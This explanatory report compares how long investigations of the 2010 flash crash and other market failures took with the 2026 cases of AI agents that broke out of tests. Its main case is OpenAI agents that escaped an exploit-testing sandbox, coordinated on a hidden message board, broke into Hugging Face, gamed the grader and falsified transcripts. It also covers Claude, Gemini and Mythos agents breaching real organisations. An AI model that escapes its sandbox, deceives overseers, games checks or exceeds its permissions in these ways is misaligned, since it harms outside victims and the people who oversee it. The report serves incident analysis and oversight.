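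If the present timetable had applied in 2010, and its days are counted as trading days, regulators would have had the linked share orders for Thursday 6 May on the morning of Friday 14 May, four days before they published their preliminary report. They actually got a less complete version of the linked orders in late September.

The database's main advantage over FINRA's older system is that its records are more complete and already linked. The older system left out orders on exchanges and market makers' quotes, and regulators who wanted data from several sources had to link the files themselves. The database is no faster than the older system, in which staff usually began comparing records across firms five business days after receiving them.

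The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time. Building such a system from scratch was estimated to cost about $4 billion, and the agency settled for reports by the next morning. The delay matters little for reconstructing a crash, since real-time reports would have shortened a 147-day investigation by less than a day. It matters more for catching fraud. The SEC described schemes in which traders try to move their profits abroad as soon as their trades settle, and settlement took about three days at the time. Fully linked data now arrive too late to catch the money before it leaves, so investigators would have to use the raw records or ask for provisional links.

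### Twelve years from rule to database

The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). They left building the database to the exchanges and FINRA rather than the SEC, and gave them 270 days from the rule's publication, until late April 2013, to submit a joint plan. The SEC approved a plan in November 2016. In April 2020 it allowed brokers to join in five phases, and FINRA retired its older system in September 2021.

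The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the database and govern it through a committee on which each has a vote. It now has 29 owners, some of them exchanges within the same company. Brokers supply much of the data and pay part of the cost but have no vote. The SEC has since concluded that this arrangement made the system hard to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Faster automated trading raised the cost by producing more records than planned. Planners had allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but there were 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth came from computers quoting prices for options. According to SEC staff, the median number of option quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017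 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

Budget cuts have reduced the 2026 figure to about $156 million. To save money, the SEC let the exchanges and FINRA delete all data older than three years, and option market makers' quotes after six months. Those periods are long enough for a first investigation but perhaps not for correcting one. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, and Aldrich and his colleagues published their study even later. Anyone who wants to re-examine a share crash after that long may have to rely on whatever data the first investigators saved.

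### Who may look, and who pays

The original design included customers' personal details so that regulators could go straight from a suspicious order to the person behind it. Critics objected to the government collecting these details about people who weren't suspected of anything. In the American Securities Association's *ASA Applauds Unanimous 11th Circuit Court of Appeals Ruling* (2025), the trade group's president, Chris Iacovella, called for an end to the "wrongful collection" of investors' personal and financial information.

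The SEC gave way in stages on collecting personal data. In 2020 it stopped requiring individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and let the exchanges and FINRA erase the details they already held.

Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across several brokers with an anonymous code. To learn the customer's name, they have to ask a broker, through blue sheets or a manual request. The change therefore somewhat delays identifying customers but hardly delays reconstructing the timeline. Investigators are still better off than in 2010, because they can work out which orders belong together before they send any requests.

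The dispute over funding lasted longer. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that divided the cost between the brokers and the database's owners, but let the owners pass their share on to the brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the plan as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons. The court left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

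The court objected to the owners' freedom to pass on all their costs and to the SEC's use of an outdated economic analysis, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025). The court suspended its ruling for 60 days. CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database, told brokers in *CAT Alert 2025 03* (2025) that it would keep billing them during that time. After the ruling took effect, the owners paid for the system from reserves they had collected under the plan the court had struck down.

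In March 2026 the SEC approved a new plan that splits the fee on each trade equally among the owners, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The owners may not add a charge that passes their third directly to brokers. Brokers' fees end after March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. The same two opponents went back to the same court, and in May *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported them.

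By then the SEC was also asking the public whether it should abolish the database. The exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, wanted the SEC to run and pay for the database (*It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed that brokers and exchanges report substantially the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or a contractor, with funding from Congress. The SEC (2026) promised "minimal disruption" in its press release and gave the public 60 days to comment after official publication. Investors may still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which usually pass them on.

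Some conservatives had wanted the database abolished, but the proposal did not go that far, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. CNA also reports that the data was used to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. So in late 2026 regulators were using the database, but who should own it and who should pay for it were still undecided.

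### Knight Capital and the Treasury market

Two other failures help show how much an investigation's length depends on access to records. On 1 August 2012, the day the CAT rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a disused function began to run and sent out a stream of unwanted orders. The next day the company blamed the new software. The SEC published the detailed explanation in an enforcement order on 16 October 2013.

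On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds rose steeply and fell back within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. Staff from the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC investigated together. Their report of 13 July 2015 identified no single cause.

The table gives the lag from the end of each event to the main official causal account.

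| Failure | Event duration | Where the records were | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 20 minutes | Many exchanges and firms | 147 days | about 10,600 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm | 441 days | about 14,100 |
| Treasury swing, 2014 | 12 minutes | Several trading platforms and dealers | 271 days | about 32,500 |

Knight's investigation took three times as long as the flash crash investigation, even though Knight had the code, the logs and the staff who had made the mistake. This suggests that scattered records were not the main cause of delay. CrowdStrike was in much the same position as Knight in 2024 and published its full analysis in 18 days, but the SEC was building a legal case that Knight had broken the rules on controls for brokers with direct access to the markets. It had to establish facts that would stand up in court and agree a settlement,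 which included a $12 million penalty. Better trading data could have saved little of that time. With the CAT, the SEC would have had a list of Knight's orders within two days, but it would still have had to find out why the firm had sent them.

It is hard to tell how much of the Treasury investigation's length came from collecting records from markets with no common audit trail, and how much from getting staff at five agencies to agree on one text. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not have helped with either problem, because it doesn't cover government bonds.

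As a rough estimate, scattered records account for up to 87 of the 147 days between the flash crash and the joint report, or about 60%. This assumes that analysis takes two months when the records are in one place, as it did for the CFTC with the E-Mini. The estimate is an upper limit because the SEC had to examine thousands of stocks, while the CFTC had one contract. Reaching agreement between the two agencies added no visible delay, since they published the report almost as soon as the SEC had finished reconstructing its order books.

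Even a perfect version of the CAT would have covered only part of that crash. It doesn't include futures, so it would not have recorded the fund's large sale of E-Minis or Sarao's false orders.

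## July and August 2026: reconstructing the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face

The SEC waited more than a decade for a complete record of share orders, but a company that runs AI agents has a comparable record from the start because it stores their transcripts. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had transcripts of nearly all of it, but it did not realise what had happened until a week after the break-in ended, and it took another five weeks to publish a full explanation.

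The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model has to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access. On 8 July some agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used this service as a message board. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

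### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. By then the company knew how the attacker had got in and that it was dealing with AI agents, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

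OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July and had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. Its monitoring software had detected unusual activity by accounts in its research systems, where agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

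On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

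Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not tell who was behind them. OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed attacking Hugging Face, but nobody was reading them. Once the two companies compared their records, the attribution took less than a day, and OpenAI (2026) published it on 21 July.

The table counts from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the time of the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

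| Date | Publication | Lag | Ratio to 5.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face describes the break-in, attacker unknown | 3 days | 0.5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes the attribution | 8 days | 1.4 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 14 days | 2.5 |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents its side at Black Hat, a security conference | 23 days | 4.1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish causal accounts | 44 days | 7.9 |

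The event duration of 5.6 days is counted from 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when agents first reached the internet. Other starting points give shorter durations. Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days from 9 July, and puts the agents' time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days, in a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

These ratios are much smaller than the flash crash's 10,600, mainly because the agents went on for days without anyone stopping them. The end date also favors OpenAI. Hugging Face had secured its own systems on 13 July, but the agents were still running at OpenAI, and nobody there knew what they had done. If the event ended only when OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, it lasted almost 12 days, and the causal accounts came 38 days after it ended.

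### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. Its investigators later found that an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. The table lists the main signs after that.

| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
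| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time an internal team saw agents using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the package service | On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline |

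OpenAI says the 27 June responders connected the scan with agents that were using the package service as an improvised message board. At least two groups inside the company had therefore come across the message board by the end of June. But OpenAI also says the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know it existed. The information had not passed from one team to another, and faster log analysis would not have changed that.

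The decision of 27 June looks like the most damaging mistake, since it came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It was easier to make at the time than it seems now, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a security alert from a run looks like the test working as intended. To catch the problem, the responders would have had to ask whether the agents were attacking the right target.

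Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators who later worked there did not examine its safeguards or its response, and the events in training since May were also outside their remit. The admissions damage OpenAI, which makes them more believable, but no independent party has checked whether they are complete. In August the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

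### A repair that lasted two days

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders fixed the problems they had found in the running system. They removed a login that all the agents shared, blocked the path by which agents had become administrators, and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to the package service. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which the people leading the repair did not know existed.

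The repair seemed to work when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed just before 13:00 that day. OpenAI reported the administrator flaw to the software's maker, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet by a different route. By 16:01 agents were leaving each other messages again.

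Much of the problem lay in the model, although the responders had treated it as a software flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and get onto the internet. When the company later searched its training records, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as one of the training runs went on. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for results they obtained in this way, which makes a model more likely to repeat the behaviour, and a clean message board did not correct that.

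The tests also kept giving agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI had given some agents very large computing budgets, so they kept trying for days. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Unlike the 2010 trading pauses, which worked whatever had started a price fall, the repair of 6 July closed only the routes already known, and the agents kept trying others. To do better, OpenAI would have needed to know what the agents were using the service for, but not the explanation it published 51 days later. Someone could have found out by reading the messages, which were probably still in the storage that the responders had preserved from the old service. Or OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off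 until someone understood why they had brought down the service.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company had tuned its detection methods with hindsight to find this kind of behaviour, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks early and changed nothing. OpenAI now also tells staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitoring.

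### Rebuilding the attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done to its systems while its staff were still replacing credentials and rebuilding servers. It gave the attacker's log to a group of AI agents, which put the events in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of days. It did not publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy it lost by working faster.

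Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that security teams should not assume their tools will work on real attack data.

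The timeline of 27 July organised about 17,600 recovered actions into some 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

That averages fewer than three actions a minute, and about five a minute on the busiest day. By comparison, Slammer's copies had made 55 million scans a second. The agents were dangerous because many of them worked at once, through a weekend, and passed on what they found. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator control of several Hugging Face systems.

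The log recorded what the agents had done but not why. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agents had been looking for the test's answers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had contributed to the timeline but was saving most of its own account for later. On 28 July, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents had got out of the test environment.

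### Three visits to OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's premises from 29 to 31 July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

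The reconstruction relied mainly on two sources. The first was a copy of the message board, which showed what agents had told each other. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to post, and together these made up just over 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which showed who had written each message, who had read it and what they did next.

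The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it could not recover these in the time available. So the investigators estimated them:

1. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date.
2. They counted the steps between two such moments.
3. They spread the time evenly over those steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 160, step 130 happened at about 10:30.

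The investigators tested their estimated times against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them, and the estimates were mostly quite accurate. The estimates will be wrong wherever an agent spent half an hour on one step and a second on the next. Such errors hardly affect a history told in hours, but they can reverse the order of two discoveries made minutes apart. The investigators had this problem with one technique that several agents seemed to have discovered separately.

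### The sample that held 30% of the attack

OpenAI chose the first transcripts. On their first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and they got the full message board only late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later they proposed collecting a broader set of records, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing records because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

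The investigators used the message board to measure what was missing from the transcripts, much as the Witty researchers had counted packets that their telescope never received. During the August work, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators matched only three of those to an agent.

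Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since a result of three out of 15 fits a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. It put the share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches that the search had missed. The investigators had spent four days on a sample that left out about 70% of the activity they were studying.

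The sample was small and probably included too few of the agents that had organised the earlier work. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion itself, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems, which made the agents that carried out the attack easier to find.

On 12 August OpenAI told the investigators the result and invited them back. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple rule that included any agent that had used the main message board during the test. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. (Their breakdown of the 100 adds up to 101, but the error makes no difference.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though one miss in 100 is also consistent with a figure just under 95%. Because many transcripts had gaps or broke off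 early, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

With the larger set, the account changed in several ways:

- After the August 5–6 visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. By the end they could describe joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents, and name one agent that had handed out hundreds of tasks.
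- They had taken a word that kept appearing in the messages for a stage in one of these projects. It turned out to be the name of that agent.
- They found that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of a longer effort to deceive the test's scoring system.
- They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small and obvious trials, and they could not rule out subtler cases.

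Of the 44 days, 16 passed before the outsiders arrived, 18 ran from the start of their first visit to the end of their last, and ten went to writing, comments and redactions. An account published in early August would have come out about three weeks sooner but used less than a third of the evidence.

### Using a suspect as an analyst

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Even at an average of one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

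The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Each agent could direct a tree of others, and at the peak they could process 400 million tokens a minute. They searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people, and rated each example for importance. One search was for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six had considered it.

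Like Hugging Face, the investigators ran into safety filters because attackers' logs look like attacks no matter who is reading them. OpenAI had to switch off its filters for the investigators.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. The other 95% or so had run on the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The investigators described three kinds of problem:

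One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that there were other errors they had not caught.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

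The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Reading thousands of pages about agents that cooperated with each other might have made the model more likely to cooperate with other agents.

The investigators thought a sensible human researcher would have avoided most of these errors but could not have covered the material in the time available. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had no time to read much of the final results.

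Some of the investigators' conclusions are firmer than others. Anyone with access can check whether a particular agent wrote a particular message, and OpenAI repeated the most important of these counts. The figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack are less certain, because the second depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of what counted as taking part. Claims about why agents acted depend most on the analyst. The investigators read many extracts, but GPT-5.6 Sol had usually picked them, and the investigators feared its selection made the agents look better behaved or more impressive than they were.

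### What OpenAI kept outside the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI also agreed on seven questions with them, including which models had taken part, what instructions those models had been given and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The investigation did not cover the events in May, the six days in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems, or whether agents had attacked anyone else for other reasons. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's explanation of that, the most fundamental part of its account of the causes, has not been independently checked. The investigators could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they did not see its technical report before it was published.

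OpenAI could also remove anything not already public. The private version of the outside report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the published version paraphrases the rest. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that, while negotiating over the text, they kept in mind that other companies might not invite outsiders in if the report was too harsh, but they stood by their findings.

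One large gap in the reconstruction is in the middle of the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The attack had lost most of its force a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had ended their runs, but they didn't know what, and OpenAI's table of events has no entry for the stoppage. The attack may have stopped where it did largely by accident.

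### How the explanation changed

On 21 July, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" for the attack, which made the second model sound like its next product. On 28 July, it revised this account, saying the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

The explanation for the attack changed more. In July both companies wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went there mainly for clues about how a grader would judge their work. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answers for any task. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also check how they had obtained each answer.

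OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The difference matters for prevention. If companies had guarded their test answers more carefully, as someone who had read only the July accounts might have recommended, that would not have held back agents that already had the answers. OpenAI and the investigators both describe the causes as impossible tasks, agents that hardly ever gave up, and a channel through which the agents could combine their efforts.

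The two August accounts still differ on the models' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, mentions both motives. The sources also disagree on smaller details. The outside investigators report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. The summary lists the rebuilding of the package service under 8 July, but the technical report dates it to 6 July. A reader of the summary alone could miss that the repair had been in place for nearly two days before the agents got past it.

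Breached.company, a security news site, wrote that the final reports had corrected the story that most outlets, including itself, had run of a single agent at work over one weekend. Hundreds of agents had taken part, and their activity had grown out of months of earlier behaviour.

Later corrections are harder to trace because the companies revise some pages but not others. By 9 September, OpenAI had added three dated updates to its 21 July announcement, the last on 26 August. In late November 2026, four months after OpenAI had taken responsibility, Hugging Face's first disclosure still described the attacker's model as unknown.

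## Autumn 2026: incidents found late, reporting deadlines and outside investigators

A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, partly because Hugging Face had noticed and was exchanging information about it. In many of the agent incidents that became public over the next three months, the victim had noticed nothing. The agent's run ended when it finished its task or ran out of time, and the best evidence was a transcript that nobody had read. CrowdStrike's engineers must have noticed their failure within 78 minutes, but in these incidents detection often came months after the acute phase ended.

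### Breaches that sat in the logs

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its old test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. The search covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

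In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and it broke into real organisations instead. In one case it published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time of its announcement, and neither had detected the intrusion.

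The July search missed a fourth incident because the AI agents that went through the records overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR. One of them involved a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

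Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is mild evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how many unknown cases the search might have missed.

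The table gives the dates for these and other incidents, mostly from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The last column gives the time from the first known action to the first public account, as a range where only the month of the incident is known.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Made public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | 221–251 |
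| Anthropic, three other breaches | from April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 |
| Google, three companies hacked | May | by 18 September | 18 September | 110–140 |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May, 9 June | by 28 September | 28 September | 123 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 10 September | 24 September | 98 |
| Philadelphia police website | 18 July | by 9 October | 9 October | 83 |
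| UK test of Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | by 4 August | 4 August | 10 |

Google confirmed its three breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Its Gemini model guessed a password in one case and found passwords or other credentials in public code in the other two. Irregular, a security start-up, ran those tests and had also built the ones Claude got out of. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during an Irregular test, and Irregular's spokesperson said the episode involved the problem Anthropic had already described. Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic described that problem and encouraged other companies to search their records. It's unclear whether Google had not yet looked or had looked and kept quiet.

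In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent reached no personal information. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken too long. The government told the public two weeks later.

The Philadelphia case was much less serious, but it shows that such records can look nothing like a security problem. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page belonging to the city's police, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam and never reached the police.

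### Incidents found by outsiders

Two groups of outside researchers, neither with access to any company's transcripts, found agents at work. On 4 September members of the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents' pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

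OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the case similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published. It added that neither it nor other AI companies had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised a framework within weeks. OpenAI already knew about the posts, so the delay had little to do with finding the evidence.

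Transluce, a nonprofit research group, looked for traces of agents in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens web pages for its users and reports what it finds. Between 23 September and 14 October, Transluce published five reports, whose subjects included attempts to hack US and Canadian government websites. But public traces rarely identify the agent's owner. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company. Two of the five reports in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* list both the model and its operator as unknown.

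Researchers who studied worms could often say exactly what a program had done but not who had launched it. A company with transcripts can trace an action to a particular agent within minutes, but someone has to think to search for it first.

### Cases reported within days

Some incidents were reported quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 from 25 to 28 July and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so its staff probably had more reason to check what it did there than people who believed their test was sealed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case,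 it tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project, and when the project's maintainer refused the code, it created fake users to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time was up.

By then OpenAI was looking for such incidents, and it also caught and reported those of 20 September, 3 October and 6 October within days or weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an extensive review of how its agents had used the internet during training and testing.

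That suggests the delays of spring and early summer happened mostly because nobody was looking. Anthropic took about a day to find its three incidents once it started, but for three months, until OpenAI's announcement, it had no reason to look. A quick public notice can therefore help other companies find their own incidents sooner, even if it doesn't explain what happened.

### The Agent Incident Ledger

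In October 2026 Manifold Security, a company that sells security products for AI agents, published a count of such delays called the Agent Incident Ledger. It lists 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The incidents range from agents escaping their test environments to attacks on widely used software. For each one, Manifold recorded when the first action happened, when the incident was disclosed and how much the disclosure revealed.

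The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and from discovery to disclosure 20 days. This suggests that companies lost more time before they noticed an incident than after, though medians can't simply be subtracted to conclude that a typical incident went undiscovered for 50 days. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack 13 days after its agents first reached the internet, which was faster than most disclosures.

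The disclosures often left out details an investigator would want. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of them fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, about seven of the 59 incidents. Manifold also checked core details of the agents' setup, such as their instructions and reasoning settings, and found that 92% of these were not fully disclosed.

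Such details matter because the same action can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to the tools an agent can use, the reasoning it writes down and the way its developer trained it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer stopped working. Someone who learns only that "an AI agent broke a computer" can't tell whether to restrict the agent's access, monitor its reasoning or change its training. The paper also notes that written reasoning can reveal a plan directly, as when one of OpenAI's agents wrote about cheating on a test by skipping parts of it.

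Manifold, the ledger's author, has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous and companies look slow. The dates come from public reports, so others can check them, but Manifold chose which events to include. A wider definition would add many small cases like the Philadelphia form.

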